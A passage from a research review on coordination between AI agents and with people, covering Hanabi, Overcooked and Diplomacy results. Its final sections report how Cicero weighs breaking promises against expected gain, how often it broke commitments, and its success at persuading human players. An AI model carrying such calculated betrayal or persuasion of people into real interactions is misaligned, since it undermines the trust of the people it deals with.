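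Results from separate teams agree less well. Cui and colleagues' Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 in Hanabi cross-play. But when Yu, Qiu and colleagues added Other-Play to three self-play methods in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), the cross-play score dropped each time. SAD's score fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The standard errors are close to 1 point, so the smaller drops may be chance, but Other-Play didn't produce the 13-point gain of the original Other-Play experiment. The two experiments clearly differed in other ways, since SAD without Other-Play scored 14.12 in the 2023 experiment and 2.52 in the original.

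### Agents trained by different methods

A more basic objection is that zero-shot coordination requires all the designers to agree on a method. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent pulls the odd lever and scores 0 with every self-play agent, because self-play agents pull one of the other nine. With those partners, it would do better to pull any of the nine and match one time in nine. Other-Play is the right choice only for a designer who expects the others to use it or to reason in the same way.

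Keane Lucas and Ross Allen studied this problem in 2022 by pairing agents from different training methods, and they proposed a method called Any-Play for such pairings. Wolski and colleagues say their own work avoids the problem because they assume that the designers have already agreed.

Cui and colleagues showed how much can go wrong in Hanabi without a shared convention. They built two test partners, one that mostly hints colours to signal that a card is playable and one that mostly hints numbers.

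| Method | Other runs of the same method | Partner that hints colours | Partner that hints numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 4.05 | – |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 |
| K-level reasoning, all levels at once | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 |
| K-level reasoning with a best response | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 |

The partner that hints numbers is an Other-Play agent, so Other-Play and off-belief learning lead to different conventions in the same game. An off-belief learner scores about 9 points lower with an Other-Play agent than with another off-belief learner. Each method rests on a sensible principle and reliably leads the agents trained with it to the same convention, but designers still have to coordinate on which principle to use, as with payoff dominance and risk dominance in the stag hunt.

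Yu and colleagues also paired agents trained with different methods. SAD agents averaged 14.12 with agents from other SAD runs and 11.32 with agents from two other self-play methods. Adding Other-Play lowered the cross-method average to 9.25. Replacing 20% of the partner's moves with random ones in the last fifth of training instead raised it to 13.19, and raised the average with other runs of the same method to 14.70.

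They had the idea for this remedy after measuring how often a new partner would choose the same move as the agent's training partner. Across 900 pairings, the correlation between this similarity and the score was between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the method, so similarity accounts for about four fifths of the variation in scores. Part of the correlation comes from the 30 pairings of an agent with itself, where the similarity is perfect and the score is high. Still, how well agents like these do with a new partner seems to depend mostly on how closely that partner's moves match those of their training partner.

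Defenders of zero-shot coordination can reply that sharing a training method requires much less agreement than sharing conventions. One agreement on a method could cover thousands of games, including games nobody has invented yet, whereas a convention for Hanabi is useless in Overcooked. Treutlein and colleagues note that a central authority could recommend a method and a tie-breaking rule. This is a good reply for robots or vehicles that follow a common standard, but it means that the agents coordinate because of an earlier agreement among people. It also offers little to an agent whose partners never agreed to the standard, and most people haven't.

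### When the players want different conventions

Other-Play, off-belief learning and the entropy theorem all apply to players who share one score. Treutlein and colleagues mention that equilibrium selection can be harder in other games because the players may prefer different equilibria, but they don't address this.

Their proof that no designer gains by abandoning the agreed method depends on the shared score. If a change helped one designer it would help them all, and the method already gives them the highest score they can reach without labels. The argument fails in the evening-out game. If the designers have agreed that their agents will each toss a coin, either designer can gain by sending their agent to its favourite event every time. This raises that agent's average score from 0.75 to 1 and lowers the other's to 0.5.

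An arbitrary tie-breaker would be more useful here than in Hanabi. If both designers had committed to a rule that selects the opera, the player who prefers football would earn 1 by complying and 0 by going to the football alone, so neither player would want to break the agreement. But the designers would need shared names for the two events, and they would have to accept the rule before knowing whom it favours. Once they know, they have to bargain over which rule to choose.

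## Do agents trained without human data play well with people?

Other-Play and off-belief learning can lead separate training runs to the same conventions, but people learn their conventions from other people. An agent that has never seen human play may therefore coordinate with every agent trained the same way and still misread a person. Researchers have tested this mainly in Hanabi, where players must work out what a hint means, and in Overcooked, where they share a kitchen.

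### Hanabi with human partners

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* includes a small test with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent got luckier decks.

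| Agent | Average score with people | Games that ended in a third mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 85% |

The Other-Play agent scored higher than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on 3. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it scored less than half of that with people, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee a good score with human partners.

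These averages are generous because the researchers let a team keep its points after a third mistake. The standard rule gives such a team 0. Under that rule, the Other-Play agent could have averaged at most 13.75 and the self-play agent at most 3.75, even if every other game had earned the full 25 points.

Rule-based agents, which follow hand-written rules, are the main alternative to trained ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), the best of them averaged 15 points in Hanabi when playing with people, while pairs of people on the website hanab.live averaged 17.

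In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues asked people to play with both kinds of agent. People preferred the rule-based teammates although the scores were similar, as Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) report in *The Convention Gap*. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, to find out what people like in a teammate. It had 241 participants and eight agents, including off-belief learners, an Other-Play agent, rule-based agents and one that moved at random. The researchers first measured how the agents behaved in games without people, then checked which measurements predicted the participants' opinions.

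The score that a person and an agent reached together only weakly predicted whether the person liked the agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's moves were, how well it played with unrelated AI agents, and how often it made obviously good or bad moves. Discarding a card it knows is playable, for example, is an obviously bad move. Hanabi players can't explain their moves, so one such move may badly damage a partner's trust.

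An agent's score with other AI agents also depends on which agents they are. In Siu and colleagues' tests, the level 4 off-belief learner had the highest average of any agent, 23.93, when paired with other runs of its own method. It averaged 13.54 with the whole pool of unrelated agents, behind the Other-Play agent's 16.40.

### How far people read beyond a hint

A low score shows that two players failed to coordinate, but not which conventions they lacked. The convention gap measures conventions more directly. It is the failure rate predicted from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, minus the actual failure rate. Fukushima and colleagues introduced the measure, and Fukushima and Puphal also used it for off-belief learners.

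Suppose a player knows from hints that a card in their hand is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile 3. Given the cards the player can see, the card is equally likely to be any of eight: red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2, blue 5, or either of two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s fit on a pile, so playing the card fails with probability 5/8. If players succeed in such situations more than 3/8 of the time, the gap is positive.

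Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. A positive gap is therefore evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information, though not necessarily through a shared convention.

They applied the measure to 425 games between people on hanab.live and to 2,040 games from an older study, in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents, picked at random for each game. Two of these agents, Full and Intentional, choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without considering what action they will prompt.

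| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People took similar risks with all three agents but failed about twice as often with Outer. Differences in who played with each agent don't explain this, since all 22 participants who played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. Counting games that ended in a third mistake as 0, the average score was 12.1 with Intentional and 2.9 with Outer.

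Reading more into a hint than its literal content can also backfire. When people with human partners played a card that no hint had pointed to, 22.3% of these plays failed, compared with the 68.5% predicted from the hints' literal content. With AI partners, 84.3% failed, compared with a predicted 72.2%. Some people may have read a message into the agent's hints that wasn't there. But if a partner mostly hints at playable cards, the remaining cards are also less likely to be playable than the literal calculation suggests, and the website's players probably had more experience than the study's participants.

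### Conventions that people and agents share

Fukushima and Puphal break the gap down by situation and compare people with off-belief learners. For level 5 agents, the overall gap is 21.7 points in the same 425 games between people and 27.6 points in a second set of 1,858 games from the same website. The pattern across situations is almost identical in the two sets, with a correlation of 0.97.

| Situation in which the player plays a card | Gap for people | Gap for level 5 agents |
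|---|---|---|
| Just after a colour hint about that card | 40.9 | 40.3 |
| Just after a number hint about that card | 20.1 | 11.9 |
| Just after a colour hint about another card | 61.3 | 13.7 |
| Just after a number hint about another card | 41.1 | 10.3 |

The first row is encouraging for training without human data. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's number, so a player who took the hint literally would be reckless to play the card at once. But the website's players and the level 5 agents both treat the hint as a signal to play, and the agents learned this without seeing a human game.

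The main difference is in hints that point to one card but are about another. In one such convention, which the website's players call a finesse, the partner responds to the hint by playing a different card, from an agreed position in the hand. Taking the hints literally predicts that 69.6% of 193 plays of this kind would fail, but only 5.7% did. Plays after a colour hint about another card make up 2.64% of people's plays and 0.28% of the level 5 agents' plays.

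Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse, because all its levels build on a literal reading of hints. If so, adding more levels would not teach the agent that a hint about one card can be an instruction about another.

People do not work out the finesse during a game either. The website's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, and pairs who had hardly played together in the recorded games already had a gap of 22.1 points. These players are strangers who share a culture, like Schelling's students in New York. People who play Hanabi at home may not share that culture, so the measurements describe only how this community plays.

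Level 5 agents average 24.16 points with their own copies, while the 425 human games average 18.52, so a larger gap does not mean better play. A missing convention also does not always lower the score much. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the score fell by 2.0 points, because the agents often played the card a turn later. Blocking them from playing cards they knew only by colour on any turn lowered the score by 5.8 points.

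They also blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them one at a time produced losses that added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together produced a loss of 1.84 points. So conventions can partly substitute for each other. An agent might manage without one human convention if it knows several others, although these experiments only paired agents with their own copies.

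### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests with people are not only expensive but also hard to compare when the volunteers differ. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) address this in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a public competition in which agents play Hanabi with human proxies. They built the proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live:

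1. They trained a neural network to predict the move a person made, given everything that person had seen in the game. This produces a clone of human play.
2. They let the clone improve through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone's choices.

The second step matters because a clone plays poorly in situations that are rare in human games. Without that step, the clone scored 0 in about 71% of three-player games, compared with 0.27% for the finished proxies. When playing with copies of themselves, the proxies average about 22.8 points in two-player games and 21.0 in three-player games.

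The proxies still resemble people by several measures. In two-player games, their most likely move matches the human move 63% of the time, slightly below the rate for the clones. Matching the exact move is a demanding test, since a player often has several sensible options. When a hint is available, the proxies give one 45% to 48% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

Entrants may train on only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players. They never receive the proxies. Instead, they register in advance and get a single evaluation of 1,000 games through a server, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies' quirks.

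The first results included methods that used human games and methods that did not. A "best response to a clone" is an agent trained to play with a clone, which is a model trained on human games to imitate people. Fictitious Co-Play uses no human games and instead trains an agent with many different self-play agents.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
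| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Public set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone alone | Public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |
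| Human proxies | Full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

With two players, an off-belief learner that has never seen a human game comes within two points of the proxies' own score and beats every method restricted to the public games. The colour-hint convention it shares with people probably helps. But results vary widely among agents trained without human data. Other-Play scores 7 points less, and plain self-play 11 points less. Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained off-belief learner for three players, so its lead may not hold there.

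Human data helps a great deal when there is enough of it. In two-player games, a best response to a clone scores over 3 points more with the full dataset than with the public one, which moves it ahead of off-belief learning. In three-player games, the gain is almost 7 points. The public dataset is evidently too small for the methods that Dizdarević and colleagues tried.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training in Hanabi, though it learned from human writing. Giving it a description of the website's conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but it still scored 0 in at least half of those games. With three players, it had the highest score of any method restricted to the public games. Each test had only 100 games, and results from a model this old are a poor guide to how the language models of late 2026 would do.

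### What imitation models lose

A proxy can match people's moves most of the time and still lack some of their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by training a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public two-player games, then pairing it with a level 5 off-belief learner. As a control, they trained another clone the same way on a similar number of level 5 games.

The human clone kept the most common convention. When it played its newest card just after a colour hint, its gap was 59.9 points, about the same as a level 5 agent's 56.8. It lost the conventions about other cards. After a colour hint about another card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. The clone had learned that people sometimes play their newest card without any hint about that card, but not when they do so, and 95.5% of its own plays of this kind failed.

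The control clone kept most of its source's pattern, with a correlation of 0.93, so the method can copy conventions that occur often enough. In the public games, less than 2% of people's plays are of cards without a hint, so a clone has few examples to learn from.

The challenge's own proxies learned from up to 60 times as many games and then improved through self-play, so they may have kept more. More data did improve the clones of level 5 play. But if the proxies lack the finesse, they never use it with their partners, so misunderstanding a human finesse would not lower an agent's leaderboard score. The off-belief learner's score of 21.04 could then overstate how well it would do with the website's players.

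### Self-play in Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks fetch ingredients, put them in pots and deliver the finished soup, and both score for each delivery. They can see the whole kitchen, so they don't have to infer hidden information, but they still need conventions, such as who fetches the onions and which way to walk around a counter. If each expects the other to step aside in a narrow passage, both will stand still.

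Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked to this field in 2019 and showed that self-play agents fail when they play it with people. They addressed this by training agents alongside models of human play. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) note in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* that this makes agents more robust with people but requires a lot of human data.

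Later methods try to do without the data by giving the agent more varied experience. Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this with varied partners:

1. The designer trains many self-play agents with different random seeds.
2. The designer saves copies of each at several stages of training, so that the collection includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones.
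3. A new agent trains with the whole collection, whose members no longer change.

The new agent can't rely on any one partner's habits. But in the Hanabi challenge, the same method scored only 14.01 with two players, even after training with 144 partners. An agent in Overcooked can see where its partner is going and adjust, whereas one in Hanabi has to know what a hint means before acting on it. Even a large collection of self-play agents may not include the conventions that people use.

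Cross-environment cooperation varies the kitchen instead of the partner. A single agent trains by self-play in a huge number of computer-generated kitchens, where a habit that depends on one floor plan helps little. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues found that this alone made agents better partners for people. Their attempts to vary partners as well did not work with standard networks.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a collection of self-play agents across many kitchens, then trained a new agent with this collection, again across many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what the game would look like a moment later, which it could only do well by anticipating its partner's moves. Its scores with agents from other runs clearly dropped without this prediction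 task.

They tested the agent with 73 people, recruited online, in two standard kitchens. Each person played a game of 200 time steps with each of six agents in random order. The combined method earned significantly more than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play and cross-environment cooperation. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

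Training in varied environments may not be enough. In a simpler task, two agents in a grid must go to the same one of two goals. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents with new goal positions and new partners, cross-environment cooperation earned about half as much as the combined method. Agents trained by self-play in many environments had still formed conventions about which goal to choose.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also varies the training partners, by penalising them for entering certain situations, such as standing on a particular square. The partners find other ways to do the task, and the main agent learns to work with the whole group. The method gradually stops penalising situations the task requires, such as picking up a plate, because the agent learns little from a partner that can't do the task.

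Kang and colleagues tested the method in a game where four agents must each go to a different one of four destinations, which they can do in 24 ways.

| Method | Score with copies of itself | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 987 | 236 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 |

They also report strong results with people in Overcooked. The method trained for 30 million steps, compared with 3 billion for cross-environment cooperation, though they tuned its settings separately for each environment.

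Ahmad and colleagues focus on how the agent responds during a game. One part of their agent watches the partner and chooses among several skills, and another part carries out the chosen skill. Agents of this type often end up with several skills that do the same thing, so they add a reward for making the skills differ. They report that their agent outperformed the methods they compared it with, both when playing with a human proxy and when playing with real people.

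### Do proxies and short games understate human adaptation?

People learn how a partner plays, but most of these tests give them little time to do so. Each member of the board game club played one game with each agent. The Overcooked games lasted 200 time steps. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study in which 94 people played two games with each partner, and the study's designers consider even this a limited substitute for a lasting partnership. An agent with strange but consistent habits might do much better in its twentieth game with someone than in its first.

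Proxies adapt even less. The challenge's proxies remember everything that has happened in the current game, so an unexpected move can change how they interpret later ones. But they remember nothing from earlier games, and they were trained only on games played by people who already follow the website's conventions, so they have had little chance to learn what a person would do with a partner who doesn't.

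This is a good objection to using the scores to forecast long partnerships, but it is weaker for first meetings, where a short game is the right test. It also doesn't show that proxies always make agents look worse than people would. Self-play averaged 10.16 with the two-player proxies, while the self-play agent in the board game club could have averaged at most 3.75 under the same scoring rule. Other-Play averaged 13.91 with the proxies and could have averaged at most 13.75 in the club. The comparison is rough because the agents came from different training programs and the club members weren't experts, but it doesn't suggest that real people were easier partners than the proxies.

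The older Hanabi study doesn't settle how much people adapt. The same people failed less often with Full than with Outer, which could mean that they learned to read Full's hints. But Full's hints also better suited people who play whatever card a hint points to. That card was playable 57% of the time with Full and 44% with Outer. The typical participant played only two games, and two enthusiasts made over half of all the human plays.

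Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate check on their proxies is to have people play both with the proxies and with other people. To measure adaptation, a study would also have to keep the same person and agent together for many games and report early and late scores separately. If self-play agents caught up in the later games, their private conventions would lower scores only until the partners got used to each other. If the agents stayed behind, people would be unable to learn those conventions from play alone.

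## Does modelling people suffice to beat them? The Diplomacy agents

DORA learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play and did badly among players with human habits. Other Diplomacy agents start from records of human games. If an agent could predict exactly what people will do, it would only have to work out the best response. But predictions contain errors, and an agent that relies on them completely can try to exploit mistakes that people don't make.

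### SearchBot

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, combined imitation with a short search. They first trained a neural network, the blueprint, on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. The blueprint predicts each player's orders and estimates the final scores. On every turn, SearchBot then does the following:

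1. It lists the sets of orders that the blueprint considers most likely for each player, usually five for every unit the player owns.
2. It estimates what combinations of these orders are worth by playing two or three more rounds of moves with the blueprint in every seat, then estimating the final scores.
3. It approximates an equilibrium among the listed orders with regret matching, the rule DORA also uses, and plays its own part of that equilibrium.

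The search covers only the current turn, but it more than doubled the agent's score. Against six copies of DipNet, the older imitation agent, a single blueprint agent scored 20.2%, while a single SearchBot scored 51.1%.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games with people on webDiplomacy and averaged a score of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site's rating system, in the top 2%.

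Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which relies entirely on modelling people to beat them. It assumes that everyone else will play exactly as the blueprint predicts and chooses the best response to that play.

| Lone agent | Among six blueprints | Among six of the other search agent |
|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | 17.2% |

BRBot does much better when the other players follow the blueprint, as it assumes they will. Among SearchBots, which don't, it scores less than an equal share, while a SearchBot among BRBots scores more than an equal share. Equilibrium search gives up some score against predictable players in exchange for protection against players who think ahead.

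Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, then tried to find weaknesses in the agents. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same agent, and between them they played 35 games against each agent. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, after practising against the two weaker agents, so lack of experience doesn't explain the low score. But six copies of one agent also play alike, and a single outsider can score badly just because of that, as DORA did.

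SearchBot is probably still exploitable. It takes at least a minute per turn, which is too slow for training an opponent against it, so Gray and colleagues trained a fast imitation of SearchBot and then trained an agent to beat the imitation. That agent scored at least 42% against the imitation. The real SearchBot is stronger, so a similar opponent would probably score lower against it.

In one check relevant to equilibrium selection, they ran the equilibrium calculation twice on the same position and averaged the results. The average was about as close to an equilibrium as either result alone, so the two calculations gave compatible answers, unlike two separate DORA runs. This is probably because both calculations used the same human-like candidate orders and assumed the same human-like play afterwards.

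### Planning with a penalty for unusual play

Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues proposed a more flexible combination in 2022, called piKL. It assumes that people want to win but also tend to play as people usually do. Let τ be an imitation policy trained on human games. Each player i chooses a policy π_i to maximise

u_i(π_i, π_others) − λ × D(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the player's expected payoff, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

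D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

The divergence is zero if the player acts exactly as the imitation policy predicts, and grows as the player more often chooses moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of move a against the others' current policies, the best compromise is to choose a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

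All the players' policies affect each other's payoffs, so the planner updates them together many times, using a version of the Hedge learning rule.

Suppose a player can support a neighbour or attack it. In similar positions, people support 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Supporting leads to an expected final score of 0.15 and attacking to 0.20. The odds of attacking are then

(0.1/0.9) × e^(0.05/λ).

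At λ = 0.1, the exponential is about 1.65 and the odds are 0.18, so the player attacks 15% of the time. At λ = 0.01, the exponential is about 148 and the odds are 16.5.

| λ | Probability of attacking |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

The penalties explain the jump. Always attacking has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, far more than the 0.05 gained by attacking, but at λ = 0.01 it is only 0.023.

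Outside two-player zero-sum games, the penalty can also help select an equilibrium. If several ways of cooperating work equally well, the penalty favours the one that people use. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the planner's policies converge to the only equilibrium of the game with penalties. They have no such proof for seven players, so whether the penalty works in full Diplomacy has to be tested by experiment.

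### Why Diplodocus uses several values of λ

No single λ describes people well. Suppose the imitation policy gives two moves equal probability, but one is a blunder worth 0.2 less than the other. With λ = 0.01, the planner predicts that players will blunder about twice in a billion turns, and people blunder far more often than that. With λ = 0.1, it predicts the blunder 12% of the time, but it also predicts that players will ignore smaller gains, such as the 0.05 in the previous example.

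Bakhtin and colleagues therefore have the planner draw λ at random, which amounts to assuming that some players follow custom closely and others calculate. If a quarter of players have λ = 0.1 and the rest have 0.01 or less, the planner gives the blunder a probability of about 3% and still predicts that most players will take the smaller gain.

Their agent, Diplodocus, treats λ values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 as equally likely for every player, including itself. Including itself makes its model of the other players realistic, since they don't know its type. After predicting their play, it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which is close to a best response. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, so that its openings are varied and look more human.

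Training follows the same steps as DORA's, except that human-regularised planning replaces regret matching and the imitation policy never changes. The value network therefore learns what positions are worth when play continues in a strong but human-like way. An imitation policy on its own would misjudge positions that require accurate defence, because it blunders too often to hold them. Of the two versions, Diplodocus-Low trains with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

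As DORA trained, its most likely orders matched human orders less and less often. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves well while its score in games with six human-like agents rose, so the penalty worked as Bakhtin and colleagues intended.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. Each turn lasted at most five minutes. The organisers paid the players by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion.

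| Participant | Games | Average score | Standard error (points) | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| A human player | 13 | 25% | 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| A human player | 7 | 22% | 9 | 4 |
| A human player | 57 | 22% | 3 | 5 |
| Best response to imitation | 50 | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average than everyone else who played more than two games. Only two people did better, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game. The Elo ratings cover the 43 participants who played at least five games, and they correct for opponents' strength and for the European power each player received. Using them still means assuming that one number can describe a player's strength against everybody.

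Diplodocus-High's 27% is more than three standard errors above an equal share, so it was clearly better than the average participant. Its lead over the best people is much less certain. It finished 5 points ahead of the player with 57 games, and the standard error of that difference is also 5 points. If the true lead were 5 points, both would have needed about four times as many games to distinguish it from chance. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus outperforms the best humans, and claim only that it played at least at the level of the experts in this group.

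The tournament also can't show whether Diplodocus is stronger than the best response to imitation, which this time was fully trained. The best response scored 23%, within the margin of error of both Diplodocus scores. In games among programs, where chance matters less because more games can be played, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, well above the best response's 18%. But five of the eight agents in that pool used Diplodocus's own kind of planning, so many opponents were of the sort that Diplodocus's planning assumes.

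Three expert players also compared the agents, each studying 28 tournament games, seven per agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two complained that the best-response agent gave other players support that made no sense, sometimes helping them take its own centres. An agent that trains only with imitations of people may learn signals that work on the imitations but confuse other players.

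The experts disagreed about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. One expert also noticed that when other players declined an alliance with Diplodocus-High, it often kept proposing the same alliance instead of looking for another. It apparently had a good model of what people usually do, but was slow to adjust when these players did something else.

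### Cicero and the full game

In the full game, where players negotiate, an agent that only imitates human play is easy to fool. Meta AI (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" People mostly send such messages after a real agreement, so an imitator may leave Paris even if it never agreed to and the move is a blunder.

In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with human-regularised planning. They trained it on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included messages. During each negotiation, Cicero goes through these steps:

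1. An imitation model predicts everyone's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions by considering what each player would gain from other orders. It does this separately for each partner, using only the conversation that Cicero and that partner share, because a player who is about to be attacked hasn't seen the messages arranging the attack.
3. Cicero chooses its own orders. From the orders that the partner might plausibly give, it picks the ones that would help Cicero most. Together these form the "intent" of its next message.
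4. The language model writes messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would leave Cicero worse off.

Cicero repeats this whenever it sends or receives a message, and finally plays its latest plan.

To teach the language model the link between words and plans, Bakhtin and colleagues had to label millions of old messages with the orders they were about. They could not use the orders that players later gave, because some players were lying and others changed their minds. Instead, they trained a separate model on games in which the players seemed to have told the truth, and used its predictions as labels. In a small test, the labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time. Experts later judged messages written for 126 situations and found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version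 that was given the board but no intents.

Cicero chooses its orders by maximising

u(a) + λ × ln τ(a),

where τ now depends on the conversation and λ is 0.003. The formula shows how much a promise is worth to Cicero. In the example with the neighbour, where people attack 10% of the time, Cicero would attack if that raised its expected score by more than 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.7 percentage points. Suppose it has promised support, and people who write such messages attack only 1% of the time. The attack then has to gain 0.003 × ln 99, or about 1.4 points. A promise therefore makes betrayal less attractive, but only because people seldom break such promises. Cicero doesn't consider that a betrayed neighbour may refuse to cooperate later because of what it said. Bakhtin and colleagues name this as a limitation.

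From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second of the 19 who played at least five. Its average score was 25.8%, and the useful comparison is again with an equal share, which is 14.3% among seven players. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, but that follows from Cicero's own score, since the six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2%.

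Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The organisers ranked players by the average of their best three games, which favours players with uneven results. This win is therefore weaker evidence of Cicero's strength than its average score over all 40 games.

The paper's title claims human-level play, and the results support that. They don't show that Cicero was better than the best human players, because at least one regular player in the league ranked above it. Its opponents also didn't know a program was playing, and none of their in-game messages suggested that they suspected it.

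### Strong tactics and weaker persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined how much of Cicero's success came from its negotiating. It reports 24 games in which two to four people played with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, this time knowing that programs were present.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so if every seat had had an equal chance, they would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. Averaged over the seven powers, Cicero finished with 6.0 supply centres and people with 3.3. This is good evidence that Cicero played better than these people in these games. But it held most of the seats, and its copies could predict each other unusually well, so the games don't measure how one Cicero would do among six strong people. The league games did test that, and Cicero had an advantage in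 them but did not dominate completely.

The researchers also had Cicero play 180 games against itself. Three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four had to stay silent. The most useful kind of message, limited to concrete moves, gained the talking copies an average of only 0.2 centres, which could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Talking did little for Cicero among its own copies, which already predict each other well. It could matter more with people, who might distrust a silent neighbour.

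To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded which orders each player planned before the negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient dropped their planned orders and followed the sender's suggestion. To identify broken commitments, they used a program that compares promised moves with actual orders.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
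|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% | – |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% | – |

People broke commitments about twice as often as Cicero did, yet they suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. By their own account, they also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half the cases the program flagged were real.

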